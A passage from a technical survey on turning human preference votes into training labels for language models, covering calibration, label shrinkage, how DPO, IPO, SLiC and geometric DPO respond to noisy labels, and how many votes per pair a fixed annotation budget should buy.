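| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.45% |

One annotation per item worked as well as 51 on CIFAR-10H or 100 on ChaosNLI, because the developer is estimating only one number from thousands of items. Choosing c also means estimating one number, so one held-out vote per pair should be enough. The annotation has to be chosen at random, because using the majority label as the single label for each item left the models badly overconfident.

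Tao and colleagues found the same pattern on two sets of skin images, but they simulated the annotators for both sets. In the simulation, disagreement depended only on the diagnosis and not on the individual image, so these results add less support.

Their artificial example shows how a test against majority labels can hide poor calibration against individual annotators' labels. In one of three groups of points, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% choose another, so the majority label is always the first class. Fitting T to majority labels reduced the calibration error measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

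They also tried choosing T with majority labels softened by a fixed 10%. This reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on ChaosNLI from 10.6% to 6.5%, but raised ResNet-50's on CIFAR-10H from 3.9% to 7.4%. The same amount of smoothing can help on one dataset and hurt on another, which is a good reason to estimate c from the data instead of copying VPO's value.

### The gap in the evidence on preferences

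None of these experiments used preference data, and there appears to be no published held-out-vote test of labels made from human preference votes. Li and colleagues came close when they compared their trained judges with ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs, but those votes came from Gemini. They used an AI model because most existing datasets have too few human votes per pair to give reliable probabilities. Having so few votes makes it hard to measure p for each pair, but a calibration test doesn't require that.

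Zhang and colleagues used human votes, but to test whether reward models could pick out the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Their own model, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test doesn't measure calibration, because a model can rank contested pairs well and still give them the wrong probabilities.

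Few datasets include several individual votes on the same item, which this test requires. Jha had to leave out PRISM, where no two people rated the same item, and the main release of HelpSteer2, which contains only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues have since released the individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, so the test can be run on both. On MultiPref, a developer could compute labels from three of the four votes and check them against the fourth. The developer would also have to decide how to treat ties and reweight the results for the two groups of annotators. With 10,000 pairs, this check would show fairly precisely how far the estimate from a 3–0 vote should shrink.

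## How label errors change what the model learns, loss by loss

A model can learn quite different things from the same votes, depending on how the developer turns them into labels and which loss training minimises. We can compare the options on a large set of pairs that all have p = 0.7 and three votes each. If the model can't distinguish these pairs by their text, it gives them all the same margin, and training settles at the margin with the lowest average loss.

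### Cross-entropy on pooled pairs

Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, the model's probability settles at the average label.

| Use of the votes | Probability learned | Margin | Change in relative likelihood (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares or single votes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4,800 times |
| Shrunk labels, c = 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 130 times |
| Majority of three | 0.78 | 1.29 | 400,000 times |
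| Majority of five | 0.84 | 1.64 | 13 million times |
| Unanimous threes only | 0.93 | 2.54 | 110 billion times |

The last column gives the factor by which DPO training raises the likelihood of the first response relative to the second. DPO's margin is β times the logarithm of that factor, so the factor is the learned odds raised to the power 1/β. For raw shares it is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Spread over a 100-word answer, this is only about 9% per word. But the exponent magnifies errors in the labels. Majority labels raise the learned probability only from 0.70 to 0.78, which makes the factor about 80 times as large. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning has the same optimum if the developer uses the same β and trains to convergence.

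Keeping only unanimous pairs distorts the result most. If each voter chooses the first response with probability 0.7, three voters all choose it with probability 0.343 and all choose the second with probability 0.027, so the first response wins 93% of the remaining pairs. With five votes, the model would learn 98.6%. In general, with n votes per pair, the odds among unanimous pairs are the true odds raised to the power n, which makes the margin n times too large. The filter also discards 63% of these pairs with three votes and 83% with five.

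Filtering also removes close pairs more often than lopsided ones. It keeps 73% of pairs with p = 0.9 but only 25% of evenly split ones, so the model trains on few close pairs and can score them erratically. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that DPO models trained only on clear preferences in Chinese-to-English translation gave tied pairs margins that averaged close to zero but had standard deviations of about 8 to 13. The models strongly preferred one of two equally good translations, in no consistent direction. When the training data included ties, the average margin stayed below 0.4 on tied pairs and above 2.3 on clear ones, with much less spread.

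### Squared and hinge losses

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep margins finite. For a pair with label q, its loss is

$$\left(m-\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2.$$

As elsewhere, m includes the factor β. When papers write the target as (2q − 1)/(2β), it refers to the logarithm of the change in relative likelihood before multiplication by β, although some papers apply that target to a margin that already includes β.

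Averaged over pooled pairs, the loss is (m − (ȳ − ½))² plus the variance of the labels, where ȳ is the average label. The variance doesn't depend on m, so only ȳ affects the optimum, as with cross-entropy. But the optimal margin is linear in ȳ here, unlike with cross-entropy.

| Use of the votes | IPO margin | Change in relative likelihood (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shares or single votes | 0.20 | 7 times |
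| Shrunk labels, c = 1 | 0.12 | 3 times |
| Majority of three | 0.28 | 17 times |
| Majority of five | 0.34 | 29 times |
| Unanimous threes only | 0.43 | 72 times |

The distortions come in the same order as before but are far smaller. Even if every label is 1, the margin stops at 0.5. Adding one half to an IPO margin, instead of applying the sigmoid, recovers the probability. This works for pairs considered separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if a response appears in many pairs, IPO's margin reflects the difference between the two responses' average win rates against randomly drawn alternatives.

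*C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO and IPO as two kinds of classification, with IPO giving the winner a soft label of σ(½), or about 0.62. Cross-entropy with that label would also stop increasing the margin at 0.5. Standard IPO therefore has heavy label smoothing built in. Unlike VIPO, it applies the same amount of smoothing to a 2–1 vote as to a 100–0 vote.

SLiC, a method based on the hinge loss, ignores the size of the majority altogether. It charges max(0, 1 − m) when the first response wins and max(0, 1 + m) when the second does. For p = 0.7 the average is

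$$0.7\max(0,1-m)+0.3\max(0,1+m),$$

which is lowest at m = 1. The answer is the same for any p between one half and 1, so raw votes and majority labels lead to the same place. A developer who needs only the winner loses nothing by this, but the margin contains no information about p.

### Geometric DPO

Furuta and colleagues, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use a soft label to scale the margin instead of using it as the probability to match. They replace each response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both responses' likelihoods. After cancellation, the loss on one pair is

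$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big).$$

A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a label of 0.5 removes the pair from training. Labels between 0.5 and 1 change how strongly the pair affects the model.

At the start of training, when the margin m is 0, geometric DPO has the same slope as cross-entropy with the same soft label. For q = 0.7, both losses increase the margin with a slope of size 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. As the margin grows to 0.85, the cross-entropy slope falls to zero, but the geometric DPO slope is still 0.17 and continues to increase the margin.

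The optimum on pooled pairs depends on the number of votes. If k of n votes favour the first response, then 2q − 1 = (2k − n)/n. Compare the pairs where k people chose the first response with those where k people chose the second. Their frequencies have the ratio (p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ, so the loss on these two groups is lowest when

$$\frac{2k-n}{n}\,m=(2k-n)\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m=n\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

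The margin doesn't depend on k, so it is the same for all the pairs together. With p = 0.7, it is 0.85 for one vote, 2.54 for three and 4.24 for five. With three votes, geometric DPO gives the same result as keeping only unanimous pairs, even though it also uses the split ones. If every label is exactly 0.7, no pair lowers the margin, so it grows without limit.

Shrinking the labels by adding c pseudo-counts to each side makes this worse. It reduces 2q − 1 from (2k − n)/n to (2k − n)/(n + 2c), which slows the early updates, but the optimal margin grows to compensate and becomes n + 2c times the correct one. For a three-vote pair, adding one pseudo-count to each side raises the optimum from 2.54 to 4.24.

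If every pair has n votes, geometric DPO multiplies all the correct margins by n. Fitting the probabilities with cross-entropy and dividing β by n would give the same chatbot, provided the model is flexible enough to fit every margin. The larger margins may therefore reflect a weaker pull toward the starting model more than a different kind of learning.

### When the model memorises each pair

So far we have assumed that the model pools its errors across pairs. A model with billions of parameters might instead fit each pair separately, and then each pair's label would determine that pair's margin.

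| Loss and label | Margin after 3–0 | Margin after 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, raw share | No limit | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy, shrunk label, c = 1 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy, majority label | No limit | No limit |
| IPO, raw share | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| IPO, shrunk label, c = 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Geometric DPO, raw or shrunk | No limit | No limit |

DPO treats a raw 3–0 vote the same way as proof that everyone agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with a true preference probability of p = 0.8 whose few recorded votes all favour one response. With three votes, that happens about half the time. DPO's best fit then never produces the other response, whatever the value of β.

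*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that every global optimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins if no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. β can only slow the approach to such an optimum. The preferred responses needn't become more likely, because the loss depends on their likelihood relative to the rejected ones. A model can therefore reach the optimum by moving nearly all its probability to responses that never appeared in the data. Fisch and colleagues consider this setting closer to practice than it looks, since most datasets have only one or a few annotations per pair.

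More data on other pairs doesn't remove this risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that a version of their three-response example exists for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. In that version, the fitted scores have at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large cross-entropy loss on new data.

Shrinkage is a sensible remedy if the model memorises, since it gives the 3–0 pair a finite margin and reduces the average error. If the model pools, shrinkage causes an error that more data doesn't remove. With three votes and c = 1, a model learns 0.74 for pairs with p = 0.9, which gives a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20. The choice between shrinking and training on raw votes therefore depends mainly on whether the model memorises or pools.

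Real models probably do some of each. Suppose training moves the model's probability for a pair a fraction w of the way from the average label of similar pairs to the pair's own label. At w = 0 the model pools completely and at w = 1 it memorises completely. With raw shares, the expected squared error is w²p(1 − p)/n. With shrunk labels it is

$$\left(\frac{2c}{n+2c}\right)^2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2+w^2\left(\frac{n}{n+2c}\right)^2\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

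The first term is the bias, which remains when w = 0. With three votes and c = 1, shrinkage reduces the error at p = 0.7 once w exceeds 0.38, but at p = 0.9 it doesn't reduce the error for any w.

In this model, averaged over all pairs, the best pseudo-count for training is w² times the one that calibrates the labels. If calibration calls for c = 1 and the model's predictions move halfway to each label (w = 0.5), the best value for training is c = 0.25. This may be why Kohli's smallest pseudo-count worked best, though Kohli did not measure memorisation.

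### How to tell which is happening

A held-out vote can also measure memorisation. The developer trains on the raw share S of n votes for each pair, keeps one further vote V on the same pair out of training, and records the model's final probability g. The votes in S and the vote V come from the same population, so a model that has only pooled will agree with both equally well. If g follows S more closely than V, the model has learned the luck of the particular voters it saw. When training moves g a fraction w of the way to S,

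$$w=\frac{2n\,\mathrm{E}\left[(g-\tfrac12)(S-V)\right]}{1-A},$$

where A is the agreement rate between annotators. With 10,000 pairs, each with three training votes and one held out, this would estimate w to within about 0.1.

Other signs can be checked without repeated votes. If the loss keeps falling on training pairs while it rises on new ones, the model is memorising. If margins grow at about the same rate on both, it is at least learning something general, though possibly from distorted labels. Retraining without some of the pairs, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, measures the effect of each pair directly but takes much more compute. Training for a single pass through the data makes pooling more likely, but doesn't guarantee it when the same response appears in several pairs.

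*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports experiments that trained DPO on pooled data with conflicting preferences and tracked the margins on test examples. The margins rose where the chosen response matched the majority's preference, but were negative and kept falling where it matched the minority's. For estimating p, the opposite signs are correct. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a calibrated model has a margin of 0.85 when A is the chosen response and −0.85 when B is. The problem would be margins that kept moving further from zero than those values. The paper treats the negative margins as a failure to serve the minority, which is fair if a chatbot should sometimes give the minority's answer.

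Noise does much less harm when the goal is only to pick winners. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps, before any of them is close to its optimum. They consider labels flipped at a fixed rate and labels drawn, like single votes, with a probability that depends on the true margin. If the examples form two well-separated groups, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero even with a lot of noise. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as the number of pairs N grows, and the gap shrinks roughly as √(log N/N).

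This supports training on raw votes, since the model can still learn which response most people prefer when a pair with p = 0.7 has the "wrong" label 30% of the time. The guarantee weakens when the groups overlap, as they would if subtle differences in the text determined what people prefer. It also doesn't cover the size of the margin, so a model can choose every winner correctly and still give each one a probability of 99%.

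### VPO's margin curves

Cho and colleagues plotted the reward margin between preferred and rejected responses while they trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit data. The margin kept growing with DPO but levelled off with VDPO. VIPO also produced smaller margins than IPO.

These curves have the shapes expected for memorised pairs, but they don't show that the model was memorising. Cho and colleagues made only one pass through the data, so the model had little chance to fit pairs by repetition, though a comment could appear in up to five pairs from the same post. Hard labels (here, majority labels) would also push margins too high in a model that only pooled. A margin can level off at the wrong value, so checking VDPO's margins would have required more votes on the same pairs.

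Robust DPO (rDPO), another method they tested, gives some evidence that excessive margins were harmful. It applies the correction for careless votes to every label, with an assumed flip rate ε. A hard label of 1 becomes 1.125 at ε = 0.1 and 1.75 at ε = 0.3. No probability can exceed 1, so the gradient on a memorised pair's margin never shrinks to zero. On LLaMA, rDPO's win rates were 28.1% and 26.6%, below even DPO's 32.7%. The correction is unbiased when the data are pooled and the assumed flip rate is right, so the poor results suggest that the model did not pool well enough or that the assumed rates were wrong.

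Fisch and colleagues suggest another way to keep the margins finite. They first fit a separate reward model, then train the chatbot by squared error to match that model's margins. Pooling happens in the reward model, which the developer can stop training or regularise before its scores grow without bound. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly note that in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers avoid fitting the reward model so closely that its scores become infinite. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, matching the reward model worked about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

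### Fitting preferences and writing preferred answers

VPO's results suggest that holding margins down improves a chatbot, but Furuta and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on several datasets, including about 60,000 pairs of plans from Plasma Plan for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. In each pair, a person wrote one plan and the larger PaLM 2-L wrote the other. The table shows how often the trained models' plans beat those of PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 on 861 test tasks.

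| Training method | Against PaLM 2-L | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.7% | 24.5% |
| DPO, hard labels | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Cross-entropy, soft labels | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric DPO, soft labels | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Furuta and colleagues call the third method conservative DPO, but it uses each pair's own soft label, so its loss is the same as VDPO's. It was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans the AI rater would prefer, but it produced the worst plans. All three methods predicted well on new pairs like those in training, but when one of the plans came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 instead of a person, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%.

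Furuta and colleagues explain this by saying that fitting preferences and generating preferred text are different aims. Their example is an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, where rewards rise steadily from one end to the other. The training data have two peaks, one of them among low-reward actions. Cross-entropy with soft labels recovers the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy stays close to the data, so its most likely action is still in the low-reward peak. DPO and geometric DPO exaggerate the differences in reward enough to move the policy to better actions. The most likely action matters for text because their models chose the most likely word at each step instead of sampling.

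The example also fits a simpler explanation, that β is too high. Lowering β lets the policy move further from its starting point without making the probabilities wrong. For the same β, cross-entropy with a label of 0.75 stops at a margin of 1.10 while geometric DPO continues past it, so the two methods end up at different distances from the starting model. Furuta and colleagues compared values of β from 0.1 to 0.5, and the best were 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO. Their comparison does not include cross-entropy on soft labels with a β well below 0.1. If that performed as well as geometric DPO, the mismatch would be mostly a matter of tuning.

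Results on the other datasets partly fit both explanations. When Furuta and colleagues removed the Plasma Plan pairs with labels of 0.8 or more, cross-entropy fell further behind DPO (68.6% against 84.8%), as expected if moderate labels stop the model too early. On summaries and harmlessness, where they had also built pairs with less one-sided labels, cross-entropy and DPO were within half a point of each other. But small margins can't fully explain the results, because IPO, which limits margins, won only 56.2% on Plasma Plan but beat DPO by three to five points on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness.

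PaLM 2-L, rather than human voters, supplied the soft labels in these experiments. Each label came from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of the responses. A version of the same model then judged the results. The study therefore tests how each loss handles soft labels without the sampling error of three votes, and its scores favor responses that PaLM 2-L rates highly. Counting each comparison as a win or a loss also enlarges small differences, much as majority labels do. When Furuta and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead, geometric DPO scored 64.8% against PaLM 2-L, DPO 63.9% and cross-entropy 60.3%. They leave tests with human votes to future work.

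Later work supports the general idea that a good fit can produce a bad chatbot. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which DPO lowers the expected reward below that of the starting model, even with unlimited preference data. The policy is too restricted to match all the preferences at once, so the best compromise depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Comparing the first two responses much more often than the other pairs would reverse the outcome. In the same example, an accurate reward model followed by reinforcement learning would raise the expected reward. This mechanism differs from the one Furuta and colleagues proposed, and it affects hard and soft labels alike because both lead to the same closest fit.

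*ADPO* (2025) compares soft and hard labels in 12 simulated settings, with ten runs each. Hard labels tended to do better under heavy random noise, while soft labels did better in two of the three settings where the test data differed from the training data. Neither kind of label is better in general, but these experiments used small synthetic problems and did not train chatbots on votes. No published experiment appears to have repeated the Plasma Plan comparison using several human votes per pair and human judges.

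Human data offer some support for letting clear preferences influence the model more than weak ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of HelpSteer3, whose annotators graded the strength of each preference. For pairs where all but one annotator favoured the same response, the audit tested whether the remaining annotator was more likely to agree when the others gave stronger grades. The grades were informative, so they can help separate pairs with the same vote counts. The audit did not establish that the grades are calibrated or that the steps between them are equal, so a loss that multiplies the margin by a number derived from them would still need votes to set the scale.

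## Whether a fixed budget should buy more votes or more pairs

A developer who can afford 24,000 votes could collect one on each of 24,000 pairs, three on each of 8,000, or a hundred on each of 240. The best choice depends on what the votes are for. It is easiest to calculate when they are used to estimate an average over many pairs, such as how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's.

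### The best number of votes for an average

Suppose the first response in every pair comes from the same chatbot. The average of p is then that chatbot's win rate, and a developer can estimate it by averaging the vote shares of N randomly chosen pairs with n votes each. Let B be the variance of p between pairs, and W the average of p(1 − p). Each vote share has variance B + W/n, as before, so the average of N shares has variance

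$$\frac{1}{N}\left(B+\frac{W}{n}\right).$$

More pairs reduce the whole expression, while more votes on each pair reduce only W/n. If a new pair costs C and a vote costs k, a budget T pays for N = T/(C + kn) pairs. Substituting this for N gives

$$\frac1T\left(B+\frac Wn\right)(C+kn)=\frac1T\left(BC+Wk+Bkn+\frac{WC}{n}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on n. Their sum is lowest when Bk = WC/n², or

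$$n=\sqrt{\frac{C\,W}{k\,B}}.$$

If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. When a pair costs as much as five votes, the best n is √10, or about 3. When pairs are free, the formula gives 0, but every pair needs at least one vote, so the best n is 1.

The table shows errors in percentage points for a budget equal to the price of 24,000 votes. The last column shows the typical error of the shrunk label (c = 1) for an individual pair.

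| Votes per pair | Error in win rate, pairs free | Error in win rate, pair costs five votes | Error for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 4 |

When pairs cost money, any n from two to five votes per pair gives a variance within about 5% of the minimum.

The formula applies to averages, so adding more pairs doesn't reduce the error on any single pair. One vote on each of 24,000 free pairs gives the win rate to within a fraction of a point, but the typical error on each pair is 24 points. Labelling every pair 0.5 without collecting any votes would give a typical error of 29 points.

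The ratio W/B can be calculated from A, the agreement rate between annotators. W is always (1 − A)/2, and if p averages one half, B is (2A − 1)/4. The ratio is then 2c, where c is the pseudo-count estimated from agreement, so the best n is √(2cC/k). If a pair costs five times as much as a vote, the rough values of c for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, 0.8 and 1.4, give about three or four votes per pair. At the same costs, if agreement were low enough to make c 10, the best n would be 10.

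The cost of a vote includes paying the annotator to read both responses. The other costs of a pair depend on its source. If the prompts already exist and a model writes the responses, an extra pair costs almost nothing beyond its votes. Prompts written by doctors or programmers cost more, which makes repeated votes on the same pair a better use of the budget.

Correlation between votes lowers the best number of votes per pair, n, because the error that voters share behaves like extra variance between pairs. In the example where a new pair costs as much as five votes, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the best n from 3.2 to 2.7, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.6.

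Sometimes no more pairs are available. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the same uniform example for benchmarks, with repeated answers from a model in place of votes. For a fixed number of questions, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using six cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance between questions "data variance" and the variance between repeated answers to the same question "prediction variance".

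### Training on more pairs or on better labels

A model that pools similar pairs is also estimating averages, so we might expect single votes on many pairs to train it well. Li and colleagues trained models on 50,000 single votes by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used the same number of votes to collect ten on each of 5,000 prompts, and trained models on the vote shares by supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared error against ten-vote shares on other prompts.

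| Training method | Prompts × votes | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Fine-tuning on the share alone | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and the share | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

Li and colleagues conclude that spending a budget on many single votes is more efficient, and attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. But the training method changed along with the allocation, and the method clearly affects the error. Switching from the squared-error reward to the logarithmic one raised the error by 0.017 for Gemma and 0.030 for Qwen, even though both rewards are based on proper scoring rules and used the same data. With the logarithmic reward, Qwen did worse than either fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning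 is also at a disadvantage because it trains the model to reproduce the share as text, so an answer of 0.6 earns no credit for being close to 0.7.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to separating the effect of allocation from that of method. Li and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. This model did better than the untrained model on agreement and calibration, but worse than the model trained on 50,000 single votes. This supports buying more pairs, though it is one comparison on one model. The gap may also reflect the amount of training. The listed reinforcement learning settings use a single pass over the data, so the run with 5,000 prompts probably had a tenth as many updates.

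Standard theory also predicts that more pairs are better. If a logistic regression has the right form, ten votes on one pair carry ten times as much information as one vote on it, so sampling noise in the fitted model depends mainly on the total number of votes. Spreading the votes over more pairs doesn't increase that noise, and it gives the model more varied text to learn from. Because the loss is linear in the vote share, training on single votes adds no bias.

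Li and colleagues' experiment also had conditions that favoured single votes. Gemini's simulated votes were close to independent, and the prompts and responses came from an existing collection of 105,000, so extra pairs cost nothing to create. Human votes might need a different allocation if new pairs were expensive or the model memorised its labels.

More labels aren't always better than more accurate ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned models on five yes-or-no tasks, with accurate labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mixture did best, and above that only accurate labels were worth buying. A large budget could buy enough accurate examples to train the model nearly to convergence, so extra examples no longer made up for bad labels. Repeated votes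 reduce sampling error but don't correct a bias that voters share, so this result supports using careful annotators more than it supports collecting more votes per pair.

### Finding the better system

Developers also buy votes to find out which of two systems is better. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, to identify the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels, it is best to collect one label each for as many examples as possible. This contradicts the common practice of collecting several labels per example and taking the majority.

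Suppose each label is right 70% of the time and examples are free. The majority of three labels is then right 78.4% of the time. The signal per example, which is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, is 0.40 for single labels and 0.57 for majorities. But the same budget covers three times as many examples with single labels, which reduces the noise by a factor of √3. Adjusted for this, the signal from single labels is 0.40 × √3 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.57 for majorities, so single labels are the better use of the budget.

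Human ratings of translations give a similar result. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected professional translators' ratings of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three translators marked the errors in every system's version of each of 181 documents. The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a second study would confirm a first. They counted a pair of studies as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in the other.

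For both language pairs, single ratings on n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than double ratings on n/2 documents. Differences between documents added more noise than differences between translators, so rating a new document improved stability more than rating the same document again.

Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also helped. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without any grouping, because a strict translator affected all the systems alike. Preference votes already have this advantage because the annotator sees both responses.

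The raters were experts, and each translation had at most three ratings, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from ten votes by less careful people. The experiment also concerns average quality. For scores on individual texts, Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which concluded that at least 15 non-expert ratings were necessary.

### Measuring how far people disagree

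Google researchers reached a different conclusion for evaluations that measure disagreement. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten. Their article summarises *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which simulates human ratings and two models, one that matches the human distribution of answers and one that differs from it slightly. The simulation tests whether an evaluation would detect the difference at each total budget and number of ratings per item.

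The table gives the smallest total budget that detected it, followed by the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy compares each model with the most popular human answer, while total variation compares the full distributions of answers.

| Source of the simulated ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
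| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, question 1 (tweets about work) | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 possible answers) | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

With only two to five possible answers, one or two ratings per item worked best when the metric was accuracy, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest, but far more ratings per item worked best when it was total variation.

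Those large numbers of ratings per item should be treated with caution, because dividing the budgets by them leaves about eight comments for Toxicity, six conversations for DICES and a single tweet for the last Jobs question. So few items can be enough in a simulation where the worse model is a disturbed copy of the better one. A real model might be worse only on medical questions, and six conversations could easily include none of those. The best number of ratings also depends on the statistic. At the same total budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the results on newly collected data, and that their simulator doesn't cover models that give soft labels.

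An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also supported collecting many ratings per item. For mean absolute error, the best number was 50 or 100 ratings per item on six of seven datasets and one rating per item on the seventh. The necessary budgets ranged from 200 to 10,000 ratings.

The choice of measure is part of the reason many raters are needed. With two options, total variation is the absolute gap between the vote share and the model's probability. For a pair with p = 0.7 and a single vote, a model that correctly predicts 0.7 has an average gap of 0.42, while an overconfident model that predicts 1 has an average gap of 0.30, so the measure ranks the wrong model first. With ten votes, the average gaps are 0.11 and 0.30, and the measure ranks the correct model first.

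Squared error doesn't have this problem. Even with one vote, the correct model averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. If two models predict g₁ and g₂ and the vote is V, the difference between their squared errors is

$$(g_1-V)^2-(g_2-V)^2=g_1^2-g_2^2-2V(g_1-g_2).$$

This is linear in V, so the budget formula applies to its average, and one vote per pair is best when pairs are free.

If pairs cost money, the best number of votes per pair can still exceed ten. Suppose each model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all values of p are equally common. The difference between the models' squared errors, averaged over many voters, then varies little from pair to pair, so most of the noise comes from the votes. The ratio W/B is about 33, and if a pair costs as much as five votes, the best n is about 13. Comparing two accurate models can therefore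 justify many more votes per pair than estimating a win rate.

### Votes from the same people

The budget formula treats every vote as coming from a new person. In practice, an annotator votes on many pairs and brings the same habits to each, such as a liking for short answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, gives the error variance for comparing systems when R raters all score the same N items. In simpler notation, it is

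$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{R}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{NR}.$$

V_item measures how much the systems' relative standing changes from item to item, V_rater measures how much it changes from rater to rater, and V_rest covers everything else. Adding items does not reduce the rater term.

Suppose all three variances equal 1 and the budget is 900 votes. If one person judges 900 items, the error variance is about 1.00. If 30 people all judge the same 30 items, it is 0.07. If 90 people each judge ten different items, so that every item gets only one vote, it is 0.013. The number of people matters a great deal here, and a developer can increase it without buying repeated votes on any item.

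In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how much such habits affect the earlier simulations. They resampled real ratings from DICES, where 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. One version drew raters separately for each conversation, while another kept the same raters for all of them, which preserved each person's habits.

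With a budget of 1,000 ratings, keeping the same raters increased the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 when the measure was the average absolute difference between distributions. The best number could be higher, because 100 was the largest tested. Making the two models harder to distinguish raised the budget needed for that measure from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings. When the measure was accuracy and the raters stayed the same, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to detect the difference between the models.

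The test was repeated on the Toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. For the average absolute difference, preserving the batches raised the best number of ratings per comment from 9 to 20 and the budget from 500 to 1,000. For accuracy, the best number stayed at one, but the budget rose from 500 to 2,500.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider more annotators per item. The DICES result supports a larger pool of annotators more directly than more votes per item. In their simulation with fixed raters, everyone rates every conversation, so one rating per conversation would mean that one person rated them all. The simulation didn't test assigning different conversations to different people, which would bring in more people without using more votes. The Toxicity result is closer to that arrangement, and one vote per item was still better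 for accuracy there.

### Vote counts by purpose

The table combines these findings with the sampling calculations and with Kohli's results on how quickly extra votes stop helping. None of the evaluation studies used votes on pairs of chatbot responses, so their numbers are only a rough guide to preference data.

| Purpose | Votes per pair | Basis |
|---|---|---|
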